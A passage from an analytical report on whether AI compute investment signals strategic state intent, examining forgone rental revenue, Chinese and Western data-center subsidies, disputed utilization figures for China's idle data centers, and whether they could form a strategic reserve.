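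An analyst who took the apparent glut of 2025 as a sign of strategic intent would have had to withdraw that conclusion six months later, even if no government's intentions had changed. The same problem would arise in reverse if rents collapsed in 2027. Unless an analyst can show that the builders knew about the surplus when they invested, companies with no strategic intent will keep coming under suspicion and being cleared as the market changes.

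### Turning away paying customers

When compute is scarce, an owner who keeps chips from paying customers gives up revenue. This is better evidence of a non-commercial purpose than idle capacity is, since chips may sit idle simply because nobody wants them.

A company that withheld 100,000 H100s from the market for a year would have given up about $1.5 billion in rent at October 2025 prices, or about $2.1 billion at March 2026 prices. If the chips had had no customers, it would have given up nothing. A high market price therefore makes the decision to withhold chips stronger evidence of strategic intent.

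Forgone revenue also avoids the main weakness of overbuilding as an indicator, which is that more companies overbuild for innocent reasons during a boom. If the boom leads to a shortage, withholding compute means giving up more revenue, and a company with no better use for its chips will want to rent them out. The owner knows the rental price and can start renting at any time, so a forecasting error is a less convincing explanation. In Fearon's terms, the owner is knowingly sinking a cost for as long as it turns customers away.

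Outsiders can sometimes tell when a company is using much of its compute for something other than serving customers. They can compare its sales with its installed chips, or ask customers whether it has refused their orders. If it has a waiting list while a large share of its compute serves no customers, the company must be using that compute for something else.

AI companies often forgo revenue for commercial reasons. Training a new model uses chips that could serve customers today, but the company hopes the model will eventually earn more than the revenue it gave up. OpenAI, for example, splits its compute roughly evenly between research and customers. Meta could rent its compute to others, but it uses most of it to improve its advertising and develop its own AI. In early 2026, SemiAnalysis found that companies renting chips would not give them up even as prices rose, because they needed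 them for their own products.

A winner-take-most race makes this behaviour still more attractive. If a better model could win a dominant share of the market, a company might rationally refuse billions of dollars in sales to finish it sooner. Turning customers away is therefore, on its own, very weak evidence of strategic intent.

The test is more useful if it compares companies. A developer that uses half of its compute for research looks normal beside OpenAI. One that used 90 percent for research during a shortage would be unusual, but it might be a young company with no product yet. The case for a strategic purpose would be much stronger if this continued for years and none of the resulting models reached customers, because the owner would then have no obvious way to recover what it gave up.

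An analyst would also have to find out who made the decision. In June 2026, Fortune reported that the Trump administration was limiting access to the most advanced American models, and that Anthropic's customers might turn to other suppliers to avoid being cut off. The government was putting American companies' sales at risk, which suggests that it valued something more than the revenue. But the risk to sales doesn't show whether it was trying to prevent misuse, protect American technology from rivals or gain an advantage over them.

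The test would also miss a defence ministry that rents chips at the market price, because the chips' owner forgoes no revenue. The cost falls on the public budget instead.

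## State-subsidised compute

Governments take on the cost of a data center subsidy knowingly and usually announce it. If no investor would finance the data center, the government must want something from it that customers do not pay for, whereas a company that builds too much may have misjudged its market.

Suppose a data center costs $10 billion and its expected earnings are worth $8 billion today. No company will build it alone. If a government contributes the missing $2 billion, it presumably values the center's other benefits at $2 billion or more, but the size of the subsidy doesn't show which benefits it wants. This inference fails if a company would have built the center anyway, because the government has then given $2 billion to shareholders and the investment doesn't exceed commercial demand.

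At least five purposes could lead a government to pay, and each would tend to produce a different kind of subsidy.

| Purpose | What the government hopes to gain | What the subsidy would probably look like |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial policy | Stronger chip and AI companies at home | Money for local suppliers, or for small companies that adopt AI |
| Regional development | Jobs, tax revenue and electricity demand in poorer areas | Sites far from customers, and districts that compete for them |
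| Insurance against export controls | Compute that foreigners cannot cut off | A requirement to use domestic chips even when foreign ones are better |
| Prestige | Something impressive to open | Targets for size, with little interest in use |
| Military or political advantage | Power over rivals | State control of the machines, with capacity held in reserve |

### Eastern Data, Western Computing

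China is the best place to try to separate these purposes, because several levels of its government subsidise compute in different ways. The best-known programme is Eastern Data, Western Computing, which the central government named in 2021. China's largest cities and technology companies are mostly in the east, while the west has open land, a cool climate and more wind and solar power than it can use. Under the plan, western data centres do work that can wait, and eastern ones handle requests that need an instant answer. The Strategist's *Abundant electricity isn’t enough* reports that 633 large data centres were operating under the programme by 2024.

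The programme has eight national computing hubs. According to China Money Network's *China’s Shift to Western AI Data Centers Signals Tech Boom* (2026), regions with hub status get investment and preferential access to digital infrastructure, but must also meet strict targets for clean power and for how much of their capacity is in use.

Much of the plan is a response to surplus electricity in western China, where grids often have to turn away wind and solar power because nobody nearby can use it. Ma (2026) argues in *Are Data Centers the Solution to China’s Renewables Excess Capacity?* that Beijing wants data centers to absorb this surplus. The country's latest energy plan treats compute as a new source of electricity demand, and the largest data center clusters are in Inner Mongolia and Ningxia, where grids waste a high share of renewable power. Ma adds that China's growing solar panel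 exports are causing a backlash abroad, which gives Beijing another reason to use clean energy at home.

Regional development is the other obvious motive. In the southwestern province of Guizhou, residents interviewed for The Straits Times' *China’s AI ambitions hum in Guizhou’s hills* (2026) credited the data centers with better roads and jobs closer to home. Although Guizhou's economy grew by an average of 7.4 percent a year over the past decade, its wage growth was the second lowest in the country. The province also has one of China's heaviest debt burdens, and The Strategist reports that it has not made a profit on its data centers.

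The location of these data centers is weak evidence of strategic intent, because China would have surplus wind power and a poor interior to develop even if it had no foreign rivals. However, Andrew Stokols of Singapore Management University told The Straits Times that Chinese policy documents linked computing power to national power even before ChatGPT appeared.

Beijing also says that it builds ahead of demand. In September 2026 the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology published *信息通信行业发展“十五五”规划* (2026), a five-year plan for telecoms and the internet, which calls for information infrastructure to be "moderately ahead" of need. This policy rules out one innocent explanation, that the government has simply overestimated present demand. But the ministry applies the same principle to fast broadband, so it looks more like a general doctrine about infrastructure than a plan specific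 to AI.

Judging by its numbers, the plan does not look like a crash programme either. China had 1,590 exaflops (billion billion calculations per second) of AI compute in 2025 and aims for 9,800 by 2030. By June 2026 it already had 2,185, up 177 percent from a year earlier, according to China Daily's *Nation's smart computing scale surges* (2026). Reaching the target from there requires growth of only about 40 percent a year. The planned investment of 3.8 trillion yuan ($566 billion) in information infrastructure is also only 0.1 trillion yuan more than in the previous five years, and it includes spending by large internet companies. Beijing may have chosen targets it expects to beat.

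In one line of the plan, the ministry says it wants military and civilian technical standards to become more interchangeable in several fields, including computing networks. Common standards would make it easier for the army to use civilian data centers, but they don't show that anyone built the centers for the army.

### Paying for buildings, customers and power

Local governments provide many of the subsidies, offering developers grants, lower rents, tax breaks and help with housing. Even provinces outside the national programme joined in. The Strategist reports that Shaanxi built 22 large data centers and three industrial parks with millions of yuan in subsidies, hoping to become a hub later. Jiujiang, a city on the Yangtze, has already paid out more than half of its 2 billion yuan industry fund, mainly for power and computing infrastructure (张 and 徐, 2026).

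Since 2023, local governments in China have also subsidised data centre customers through compute vouchers, which pay part of the bill when a company rents computing time. In some cities, vouchers cover up to 80 percent of the fees of small and medium-sized companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *China subsidizes AI computing for small domestic companies*. FPRI's *From Vouchers to Visas* (2025) puts the typical voucher at $140,000 to $200,000, although Zhejiang province has offered to cover up to 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million).

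These sums are small by the standards of AI. At $2.35 an hour, the price of an H100 in March 2026, a $200,000 voucher would rent about ten of the chips for a year. Hohhot, the capital of Inner Mongolia, budgets 50 million yuan a year for vouchers (廉, 2026), enough to rent about 360. Vouchers make much more sense as a way to get ordinary companies to use AI, because a government that wanted a decisive AI system would not spread its compute so thinly.

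Compute vouchers make commercial demand harder to measure. A start-up willing to spend only 20,000 yuan can buy 100,000 yuan's worth of computing with a voucher that covers 80 percent of the bill. The data center's accounts then show a sale at full price. An analyst who relies on those accounts will overestimate what customers are willing to pay and underestimate how far investment exceeds commercial demand.

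Electricity discounts are more revealing because they are reserved for data centers that use Chinese chips. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that local governments were cutting the power bills of some of China's largest data centers by up to half. The Standard's *China subsidizes power for tech firms to boost domestic AI chip development* names Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia among the provinces offering the discounts, and ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent among the companies that benefit. Data centers that use Nvidia or AMD chips instead do not qualify, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese provinces offer steep power discounts to AI companies using China-made chips*.

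Chinese chips use more electricity than Nvidia's for the same work. According to Semafor's *China slashes big data centers' electric bills* (2025), data centres' power costs rose after Beijing banned certain Nvidia chips that September. If a Chinese chip needed twice as much electricity, a 50 percent discount on power would cancel the difference.

The Strategist interprets the discounts as further evidence of weak demand for compute, since cheaper power also encourages use. Weak demand may be part of the reason, but a province that only wanted to fill its data centers would offer cheap power to all of them, whatever chips they used.

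### Why local governments keep building

Local officials have their own reasons to build data centers, because they have to show their superiors measurable progress. A data center also adds to local GDP while they are still in office, and any losses come later, perhaps under a different official.

Local governments behave this way towards many industries, according to figures from Huxiu. In their latest five-year plans, 119 cities, out of 293 at the same level of government, name AI as an industry to develop. AI ranks only fourteenth on the list. The "low-altitude economy", meaning drones and light aircraft, comes first with 257 cities, while 217 name advanced equipment manufacturing and 212 name new materials. If local governments crowd into every fashionable industry, their rush into AI needs no special explanation, such as a national mobilisation.

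The rush to build computing centers extends to small places such as Dong'e, a county in Shandong, which planned one for 1.5 billion yuan. Some projects run out of money. One in Guangzhou stopped completely in early 2026 after its shareholders failed to provide the promised funds. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research institute, warned in November 2025 that use of AI computing centers varied widely. It said that those led by local governments or state investment platforms in particular needed to deliver more value.

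President Xi Jinping has complained about the duplication himself. At a meeting on urban development in July 2025, he said that new projects were always the same few things, namely AI, computing power and new-energy vehicles. Bloomberg Law's *Xi Questions Local Officials on EV, AI Plans in Rare Rebuke* (2025) quotes him asking, "Should every province in the country be developing industries in these areas?" The People's Daily, the Communist Party's newspaper, printed the remarks on its front page. Xi also warned officials against making reckless investments and then leaving before the debts came due. Vice Premier He Lifeng also warned about wasteful duplication that November (Li, 2025, *China's vice premier warns of wasteful overlap in drive for tech leadership*).

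These rebukes are evidence that the surplus is not part of a central strategic plan. If the leadership had wanted spare compute in every province as a reserve, Xi would have had no reason to embarrass local officials for building it.

Xi was speaking to the people who were building the data centers. A government with a secret programme would also deny having one, but Xi could not have misled foreign governments in this way without also telling his own officials to stop. Large projects now need national approval before construction, and The Strategist reports a rule against new large centers in cities where the existing ones run at less than half of capacity. Several expansions have been halted. If the leadership secretly wanted the surplus, it would be giving up some of it to hide that aim.

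The rebukes are much weaker evidence of whether Beijing wants compute in general. In April 2025, three months before he criticised the provinces, Xi called for overall planning of the country's computing infrastructure, in remarks translated by CSET, a research center at Georgetown University. The two positions are compatible, since he seems to want a lot of compute, but in fewer places and with better coordination.

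### What Beijing pays for itself

The central government is now trying to connect the scattered centers. In April 2026 it made computing one of six national infrastructure networks, alongside such networks as water and the power grid, according to China Daily's *China bolsters construction of national computing network* (2026). In June, Bloomberg reported that the National Development and Reform Commission, the main planning agency, was drafting a plan to spend about 2 trillion yuan ($295 billion) over five years on a network of AI data centers. *China drafts a $295bn AI data-centre plan to shut out Nvidia* (Constantin, 2026) describes a single connected system by 2028, run mostly by the state-owned China Mobile and China Telecom. Chinese suppliers would have to provide at least 80 percent of the core technology, including the chips.

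China's $295 billion plan for AI data centres was still a draft when Bloomberg reported it, citing unnamed sources. It would cost about $59 billion a year, less than a tenth of what Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together plan to spend in 2026. *China plans $295B AI data center buildout* (Virata, 2026) lists aims that include wider use of AI across the economy, quantum computing and humanoid robots, and a stronger position against the United States.

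A national network under state companies would make it easier for Beijing to redirect compute in a crisis, which would suit a government that was hedging. It would also be a sensible way to fix the existing system. *织就算力一张网* (2026), an article in the official press of Guiyang, Guizhou's capital, describes "compute islands" that regions had built separately and to different standards. Beijing would plausibly connect those islands even if it had no strategic programme.

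The requirement to use Chinese chips is stronger evidence of a strategic aim. It appears in the provincial power discounts and the draft national plan, and the consultancy Sinolytics reports that state-backed centers must use local chips. The industry ministry's five-year plan also calls for more effort to make data centers work with these chips. Local officials competing for investment would be unlikely to add this condition on their own, since it makes their data centers less attractive to tenants.

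The condition also reduces the compute available to China. Huxiu estimates that SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, can make about 2.6 million AI chips in 2026, while demand for domestic ones is at least 4.2 million. Beijing is making the shortage worse by limiting foreign chips, so it is accepting less compute now to become more independent later.

China's subsidies are consistent with insurance against US export controls. Industrial policy could also explain part of them, because Chinese chipmakers gain from a protected market regardless of US policy. It is reasonable to conclude that Beijing wants self-reliance in AI chips, but the subsidies don't show how it would use that self-reliance.

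### American, Gulf and European support

The United States also spends public money on AI, and its rivals can apply the same reasoning to that spending. In November 2025, President Trump signed an executive order on the Genesis Mission, which directed the Department of Energy to connect its national laboratories' supercomputers and scientific data into one AI platform. The order compares the effort in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project. A month earlier, the department had announced a machine with 100,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips for Argonne National Laboratory.

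Judged by who controls the machines, the computers in the American government's laboratories are a clearer case of state compute than a half-empty data centre in a Chinese county, because the government decides what they run. Some of the laboratories design nuclear weapons. The laboratories also do a great deal of civilian research in physics, energy and medicine, so an outsider would still have to find out how the Department of Energy divides the computing time.

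Federal land is a less direct subsidy. In July 2025 the US Department of Energy chose four of its own sites for private AI data centers. Three of them, Oak Ridge, Paducah and Savannah River, once produced material for nuclear weapons. The sites also have plenty of land and strong grid connections, which any developer would want, so their history does not by itself show strategic intent.

In August 2025 the US government also took a stake of about 10 percent in the chipmaker Intel in return for $8.9 billion in grants it had already awarded. It took no board seat, so the stake gives it little say over what Intel makes or who buys its chips. Washington wants advanced chips made at home because it depends heavily on factories in Taiwan, a purpose similar to that of Beijing's support for Chinese chips.

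The United Arab Emirates announced a five-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi in May 2025. Leicht estimated that year that, if the country's deal with the United States went well, it could have the equivalent of 2 million Nvidia H100 chips through 2026 and up to 20 million in the 2030s. A commercial plan to export compute could explain the size of this buildout.

American export licences also limit what the Emirates can do with the chips. Leicht thinks that, outside a crisis, seizing them and breaking the deal would be strategic suicide, because the country would get no more.

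Europe's plans are smaller. In February 2025 the European Commission announced a €20 billion fund for AI "gigafactories", each with about 100,000 advanced chips. By June it had received 76 expressions of interest, covering 60 sites in 16 member states. European regions evidently want data centers for some of the same reasons Chinese regions do. Few people would take the 76 expressions of interest as evidence that the EU wants to dominate its rivals.

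### Buying compute without a plan

The inference from subsidies assumes that a government which pays for compute knows what it wants the compute for. Leicht doubts that many do. He describes four things a country might want to do at home, each of which requires a different kind of data center:

- **Run a few sensitive AI services.** This takes relatively little compute, but the buildings must be secure against spies and sabotage.
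- **Run all of its AI services.** The country would need far more capacity, and probably subsidies or rules to make customers use it.
- **Train specialised models,** for example for the armed forces. A small number of the newest chips might be enough.
- **Train the most advanced models.** Besides enormous amounts of compute, this takes some of the world's best researchers, and most attempts to catch up have failed.

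Most of the middle-power plans that Leicht looked at in 2025 aimed for the equivalent of 100,000 to 500,000 H100s within two years. They included few special security measures and no serious proposals for training models. Their sizes were in line with what an American export rule, which Washington had since scrapped, would have allowed. If governments chose an amount partly because the United States would have let them buy it, the amount is very weak evidence of their goals.

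A government might answer that it should buy some compute now and decide later, because nobody knows how important AI will be. Leicht replies that most of these projects are too small to give a country a useful share of the market, and that they will lose political support if the first data centers find no customers. Part of his case is now weaker, because chip rents, which he worried were volatile and sometimes low, rose sharply over the following winter. Even an owner with no plan could have rented out its chips.

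His main point still holds at the higher rents. A government may subsidise compute because others are doing it, or because ministers have heard that compute is the new oil. Such a government has no definite purpose, even though it has paid for something the market would not buy.

### Features that separate one purpose from another

Who controls the machines is more informative than who owns the building. Everlyn and colleagues find that China's state-owned telecoms companies own about a third of the country's data center capacity, and that ByteDance, a private company, occupies about a fifth, nearly all of it rented. A state-owned building full of ByteDance's servers mostly serves ByteDance. It would be more worrying if the state chose which jobs ran there, kept part of the capacity in reserve or had the right to remove tenants at short notice.

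Subsidy conditions are informative about intent when they impose a burden and serve few purposes. The rule on Chinese chips meets both tests, so it points to self-reliance as an aim. Vouchers for small companies point to wider adoption. An observer would want to see conditions such as isolation from public networks, staff with security clearances or guaranteed priority for the armed forces before suspecting a military purpose. Even these could have other explanations, since hospitals and banks also need secure computing. A government could keep such terms secret, too.

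A government that merely misjudged the market should stop spending once demand fails to appear, as Beijing has partly done by halting expansions and tightening approvals. One that keeps funding an empty data center probably has another reason. That may be a local official's reluctance to admit failure, just as Japan's reprocessing policy may survive because it is hard to stop. Continued support is more suspicious if it comes from a national government with no local jobs or reputations to protect.

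Observers have to give subsidised sites time to attract customers. Ulanqab, a city on the grasslands of Inner Mongolia, was better known for tourism, but DeepSeek and other leading AI companies are now building there. Early support for such a remote site could have looked wasteful and still turned out to be a good commercial investment.

The size of a subsidy, the number of projects and the language of official plans are much less useful as indicators of strategic intent. A large subsidy may only mean that developers need more persuasion to build on a poor site. A long list of projects may reflect competition between cities. Any official who needs money from the central government has a reason to call a data center strategic, whatever its purpose.

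## Underused data centers

Idle computing capacity is the closest AI equivalent to a stockpile of enriched uranium beyond what reactors need. Someone has paid for it, outsiders can in principle count it, and its owner could later use it for something else. A country with many idle chips might be keeping them as a strategic reserve. China is the country most often suspected of this, but published estimates of the idle share of its capacity range from under 30 percent to 80 percent.

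### The 80 percent estimate

In March 2025 Caiwei Chen of MIT Technology Review reported that many of China's newly built data centers were empty. The article included an estimate that up to 80 percent of the country's new computing resources were unused. AIwire's *China's Race to Build AI Datacenters Has Hit a Wall* (2025) attributes that number to Chinese news outlets. Chen's sources included contractors, project managers and an executive at a server company. Their accounts are evidence that some data centers were empty, but a few interviews cannot establish a national percentage.

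The article's explanation for the unused data centers was better supported than its number. By 2024 Chinese developers had announced more than 500 AI data centers and finished at least 150. The owners expected to rent chips to companies training their own large models. More than 140 companies registered in 2024 to build such models, but only about a tenth were still active at the end of the year. Then DeepSeek released R1, a cheap and capable open-weight model, and smaller developers gave up on training their own, so the demand the owners had planned for shrank just as the data centers opened.

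A similar number appeared again in 2026. *中国算力过剩是个伪命题* (2026), a commentary published on Huxiu, traces renewed alarm to a JPMorgan report that mentioned an estimate that up to 80 percent of China's data centers might be idle. The commentary objects that the term "data centers" also covers web hosting, ordinary cloud services and supercomputers. If both numbers come from the same news outlets, the estimate was extended from new AI capacity to all data centers without any measurement.

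### Three figures and five definitions

More recent figures also disagree. The research institute of Inspur, a Chinese server maker, puts the average use of China's AI computing centers at about 30 percent. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) measures use in chip-hours, where a chip-hour is one chip available for one hour. *警惕算力泡沫* (2026), another Huxiu commentary, reports CAICT's finding that users consumed about 1.4 billion of the 3.8 billion chip-hours available in 2025, or 36.8 percent. But the industry ministry's figure for mid-2026 is 71.4 percent, according to Global Times' *China unfolds AI landscape with diversified local strengths* (2026).

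Much of the gap could come from differences in how each body defines "use". *中国算力过剩是个伪命题* lists at least five definitions in the industry. The table shows each one applied to a hypothetical data center with room for 1,000 chips.

| Measure | What it asks | Result for the invented center |
|---|---|---|
| Racks filled | How much of the space holds equipment? | 600 of 1,000 places (60%) |
| Machines switched on | How much of the installed equipment is running? | 480 of 600 chips (80%) |
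| Chip load | How busy are the running chips? | 50% |
| Effective training throughput | How much of a busy chip's rated speed goes into training the model, after delays and failures? | 40% |
| Paid use | How much of the installed capacity brings in money? | 300 of 600 chips (50%) |

An official could truthfully announce that this center runs at 80 percent, even though multiplying the first four results shows that it delivers about 10 percent of the computing it has room for. Figures for real centers also depend on the measure. The Science and Technology Daily described a center in western China, planned for about 1,000 chips, where equipment filled less than half of the racks and the installed servers ran at less than 30 percent. Its use was therefore below 50 percent by rack space, below 30 percent by server use, and below 15 percent when the two are combined.

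Comparisons with other countries often mix these measures. Guo (2026), in *让500座智算中心“好用又赚钱”*, contrasts China's 36.8 percent with an expected vacancy rate of 1 percent in North American data centers. But vacancy measures space without a tenant, so an American hall full of rented chips that nobody is using would count as occupied.

The 30 percent figure is also less damning than it looks, because it reflects inefficient use as well as idle chips. Zhang Jin of Tencent Cloud, who likewise puts average use at under 30 percent, says that chips in Chinese AI centers are about half loaded and work at about 60 percent of their rated efficiency, which gives 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. *警惕算力泡沫* concludes that 70 of every 100 yuan spent on compute are wasted on idle chips, but by Zhang's formula idle chips account for 50 of those 70 yuan and inefficient use for the other 20.

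No large cluster comes near 100 percent of its theoretical speed. CAICT's *人工智能算力基础设施赋能研究报告* (2025) says that training clusters that reach 40 to 50 percent are doing rather well. A cluster that trained models day and night could therefore still report a utilization rate of only about half.

CAICT's 36.8 percent is probably the most useful of the three figures, since it compares hours used with hours available. But it may leave out a large part of China's compute. A chip can supply 8,760 hours a year, so 3.8 billion chip-hours correspond to only about 434,000 chips. CAICT elsewhere cites an estimate that China's AI chip market exceeded 2.7 million chips in 2024 alone. Either the statistic excludes many chips, perhaps those that big technology companies run for themselves, or it counts several weaker chips as one standard chip.

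The ministry's 71.4 percent covers computing facilities of every kind, and Global Times does not define use. Including ordinary servers would not by itself explain the high figure, because Guo reports that AI compute made up 95.1 percent of China's computing supply in June 2026. If 36.8 percent of that was in use, the national average would be about 40 percent even if every other machine were fully used. The ministry must be weighting facilities differently, for example by racks, or using a more generous definition of use. Use may also have risen since 2025, but AI capacity nearly tripled in the year to June, so demand would have had to grow even faster.

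Paid use at unsubsidised prices would be the right measure of whether investment exceeds commercial demand, but none of the headline figures clearly measures it. Company accounts give some support to the view that data centers are underused. Sinnet, a listed data center company, added 26,000 racks in 2025, more than in any earlier year, but only about 60 percent of its racks held equipment, and it lost about 759 million yuan. A substantial part of China's capacity was probably idle, but no national percentage is very reliable.

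### Counting buildings

Calculating a utilisation rate also requires a reliable figure for total capacity, but estimates of China's data center capacity differ fifteenfold. Everlyn and colleagues counted more than 24 gigawatts for the research firm SemiAnalysis by tracking over 1,000 facilities run by more than 60 operators. Their total excludes about 20 gigawatts of projects with planned dates and another 30 gigawatts that developers have only announced. SemiAnalysis expects the United States to have 56 gigawatts at the end of 2026.

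Everlyn and colleagues find high vacancy and fierce price competition among China's data center landlords, but they call it lazy to assume that the country's data centers are empty, because new AI data centers fill very quickly. They attribute this mix to the industry's origins in serving small retail customers, whereas American developers have long built huge campuses for a few very large tenants. As a result, China has too much data center space overall but too little of the kind that AI companies want.

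This count is much better evidence of China's overall scale than of its idle compute, because a hall with no chips counts for as many gigawatts as a full one.

### Rationing beside idle chips

In April 2026, a year after Chen's article, China had a severe shortage of compute. Caixin's *Computing Shortage Forces Chinese AI Firms to Ration Services* (2026) reported that major developers and cloud companies were slowing their services, rationing access and raising prices. Zhipu AI had cut sales of its coding subscription to a fifth of their earlier level in January, and refunded some users in April. Alibaba Cloud stopped selling its basic coding package, and the premium one often sold out. DeepSeek's service was down for nearly 12 hours in late March.

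The immediate cause was the spread of AI agents, which can use tens or hundreds of times as many tokens per task as a simple chat. Chip supplies could not keep up. According to Huxiu, Alibaba's chief executive said that almost no chips in the company's cloud servers were idle. Paratera, which rents out computing power, reported utilization of 90 to 95 percent for 2025. In the same period, according to The Strategist, western data centers in the Eastern Data, Western Computing programme had utilization as low as 20 to 30 percent, compared with an official target of more than 60 percent.

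The shortage allows a direct test of the reserve theory, because an owner keeping chips for the state would have to turn away paying customers. China's idle centers have instead been looking for customers, who generally declined the chips. Landlords were undercutting each other, cities were handing out vouchers, and by early 2025 some investors were trying to sell their centers below the market price. The Strategist also mentions reports that China planned to sell its surplus computing power.

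### Why customers declined

Guo reports that data centers with Nvidia or Huawei Ascend chips are working at full capacity, while most of those with chips from smaller makers stand idle. This is largely because of software. Nvidia's CUDA platform comes with tools and libraries built up over years, and most AI engineers already know how to use it. A company that moves its model to an unfamiliar chip has to rewrite code, retrain staff and risk poor performance. Many Chinese chips can run the models, but switching may cost more than the company saves on rent.

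A cluster's output also depends on how well its chips work together. *中国算力过剩是个伪命题* notes that a cluster of 1,000 chips with slow connections may do less than a well-tuned cluster of 200. Tencent Cloud says losing 0.1 percent of the data packets travelling between chips can cut a training cluster's efficiency by about half. Liang (2026), in *China faces AI compute divide as advanced capacity falls short*, also blames software problems and poor scheduling for leaving lower- and mid-tier chips idle.

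Location is another obstacle. By Guo's figures, western China has 32.6 percent of the country's AI compute but only about 11 percent of the demand, while the east has 55.9 percent of the compute and 74 percent of the demand. Signals from some regions take up to 100 milliseconds to reach Shanghai, 20 times the delay planners want for uses such as chatbots and driving systems. Many local governments chose their sites in 2023 and 2024, when they expected most of the business to come from training, which can tolerate such delays.

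Chips can also sit idle because demand varies over the day. Zheng Zheng, a manager at a Shanghai network company, says in Yicai Global's *China's Computing Power Sector Faces Resource Mismatch, Experts Say* that capacity is tight at peak hours and unused at others, with no cheaper off-peak rate to even out demand. Suppose a chatbot needs 1,000 chips in the evening and 200 before dawn. A company with 900 chips would have to turn users away every evening, even though its average use over the day might be well below 70 percent.

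These mismatches explain how a surplus and a shortage can exist at the same time without any strategic plan. They also make the comparison with uranium misleading. Inspectors can add up uranium stocks from different sites because a kilogram at a given level of enrichment is much like any other. Idle chips are of different brands and in different provinces, so no single user could use the combined total.

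### Testing the strategic-reserve reading

A state that wanted a reserve for training a very large model would need many matched chips, fast connections between them and the ability to commandeer them all at once. CAICT says that training a model with more than 100 billion parameters (the adjustable values a model learns) takes a high-end cluster of about 10,000 chips. It cites figures indicating that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on 25,000 Nvidia chips over 100 days.

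Most local centers are far smaller. The one at Lichuan, a mountain city in Hubei, offers about 150 petaflops (a petaflop is a thousandth of an exaflop). China Mobile's cluster in Harbin has 6,930, as much as 46 Lichuans. CAICT considers centers of roughly Lichuan's size suitable for adapting existing models to particular industries, or for running finished ones. (Lichuan is not idle, incidentally. Global Times puts its use at over 80 percent.)

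The equipment is often mixed even within one building. A pool of 1,024 chips that China Mobile runs in Shandong contains two generations from the same manufacturer. This is a mild case, and the pool works well enough for inference. Across the country, centers use different chips, programming interfaces, cloud platforms and billing systems. Guo says that efficiency drops sharply when operators network chips from different manufacturers. A planner who wanted a training reserve would have ordered one or two types of chip from the start.

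China's large clusters are a more serious candidate. China had built 42 of them by the end of 2025, according to Global Times' *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (2026). Guo reports that clusters of 10,000 chips or more generally have over 70 percent of their racks filled but use only 25 to 40 percent of their server capacity. If that means most of the chips are idle, they could be a useful reserve, since they are numerous and already connected. If the figure instead measures the computing speed achieved, 40 percent is close to what CAICT considers good. Guo also says that these clusters have long-term commercial orders, which would make them ordinary businesses with some spare capacity.

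Some of the emptiest data centers contain few chips. Huxiu describes a new hall in western China that was designed for 100,000 Chinese-made chips but has equipment in less than 20 percent of its racks. The unused floor space and electrical capacity might save a crash programme a year of construction. The programme would still need the chips, and Chinese factories cannot make enough for existing customers.

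Chips are also harder to stockpile than enriched uranium because they quickly become outdated. Nvidia now releases a new generation about every 12 months, compared with 18 to 24 months before, so a chip bought for an emergency five years away would be badly out of date. Running a center with about 1,000 chips can also cost more than 30 million yuan a year. A government planning a reserve would do better to prepare sites and power lines first and buy the chips late, although a country that expects foreign suppliers to cut it off might buy early anyway.

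The requirements are looser if the reserve is for running models rather than training them. A government might want thousands of copies of a finished model for intelligence analysis or cyber operations. Small, scattered centers could run them, because the copies can work separately. This is the most plausible strategic use for China's idle capacity. But the companies that rationed their services in April needed compute for the same sort of work, and they had a strong commercial reason to rent idle chips if the chips had suited them. A government in an emergency could tolerate costs and delays that a business would not, so the idle centers would be worth something to it, though much less than one might expect from their number.

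### The national computing network

One objection to this reasoning is that Beijing is now connecting the centers and, if it succeeds, could turn today's disorganised surplus into a single resource under state direction. In 2025 the industry ministry adopted a plan to link public computing power, with common standards and trading platforms due by 2026. According to CAICT's *智能算力服务研究报告* (2026), the goal for 2028 is standardised connections between public computing resources nationwide.

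Each computing resource in the system gets an identifier, similar to a web address, that records what it is, where it is and how to reach it. When a customer submits a job, scheduling software looks for suitable free chips and sends the job to them. Customers can pay by the chip-hour. In its explanation of the plan, the ministry says it wants computing to become as convenient to use as water and electricity.

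The network already connects 578 pools of computing resources across all 31 provincial-level regions, according to Guo, and *警惕算力泡沫* reports that the national monitoring and scheduling platform covers about 70 percent of China's AI compute. The Strategist's argument that China has no unified, interoperable network may therefore become outdated, at least for monitoring.

Sending separate jobs to separate centers is much easier than making the centers act as one machine. In a large training run, the chips have to exchange results constantly, and a slow or incompatible group holds up the rest. A platform in Wuxi, a city near Shanghai, connects 20 centers with a combined 3,555 petaflops. Even if the centers worked together without any loss, they would have about half the capacity of the single cluster in Harbin. The platform had served 17 companies by late 2025, with sales of about 24 million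 yuan.

Distance may be less of a barrier to combining data centers than it sounds. CAICT reports a trial in which China Unicom trained a model across sites 300 kilometres apart and kept more than 95 percent of the efficiency of a single cluster. China Mobile achieved over 98 percent with a 70-billion-parameter model. These results suggest that a few large, well-connected sites could share a training run. However, most of the idle capacity seems to be in small centers with different chips, and the results are not evidence that dozens of those could do the same.

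However, software for combining different chips is improving, and a scheduling platform would be useful to a government in a crisis even if it never merged the centers, because officials would know where the chips were and which were free. They would still need the authority to remove other users, which they may well have over local state-owned centers. The network therefore makes it somewhat easier for Beijing to use its existing compute in a crisis. It is little evidence of why local governments built the centers, since they built most of them before the network and had their own reasons.

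Jimmy Goodrich, an adviser to the American think tank RAND, told Chen that Beijing may see underused infrastructure as "a necessary evil" on the way to long-term capability. That attitude would fit both strategic ambition and ordinary development policy. The Shanghai-based news site Sixth Tone compares the idle centers to the surplus fiber-optic cable of the dotcom years and expects start-ups in poorer regions to benefit from cheap computing.

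The reserve theory would be more credible if the state started replacing mixed equipment with one type of chip at many sites, ran large training jobs across those sites, or paid owners to keep machines free while customers were waiting. Such payments would be the strongest evidence of the three, because they would show that the spare capacity was deliberate.

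## Training runs with no revenue path

Idle chips may only mean that their owner lacks customers, but training a large model is a deliberate choice. If a company or government spends hundreds of millions of dollars on a training run and never sells the result, it must have wanted something else from the model. Such runs therefore seem to be a better indicator of strategic intent than empty data centers, although very few clearly meet this description, and private owners also have odd motives.

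### What counts as having no revenue path

A training run has a revenue path if its owner can credibly expect to earn back the cost from customers. The money doesn't have to come from the model itself. Suppose a run costs $100 million and the model earns only $30 million. If the owner learned methods that save $90 million on its next model, which sells well, the first run was ordinary product development, as much AI research is.

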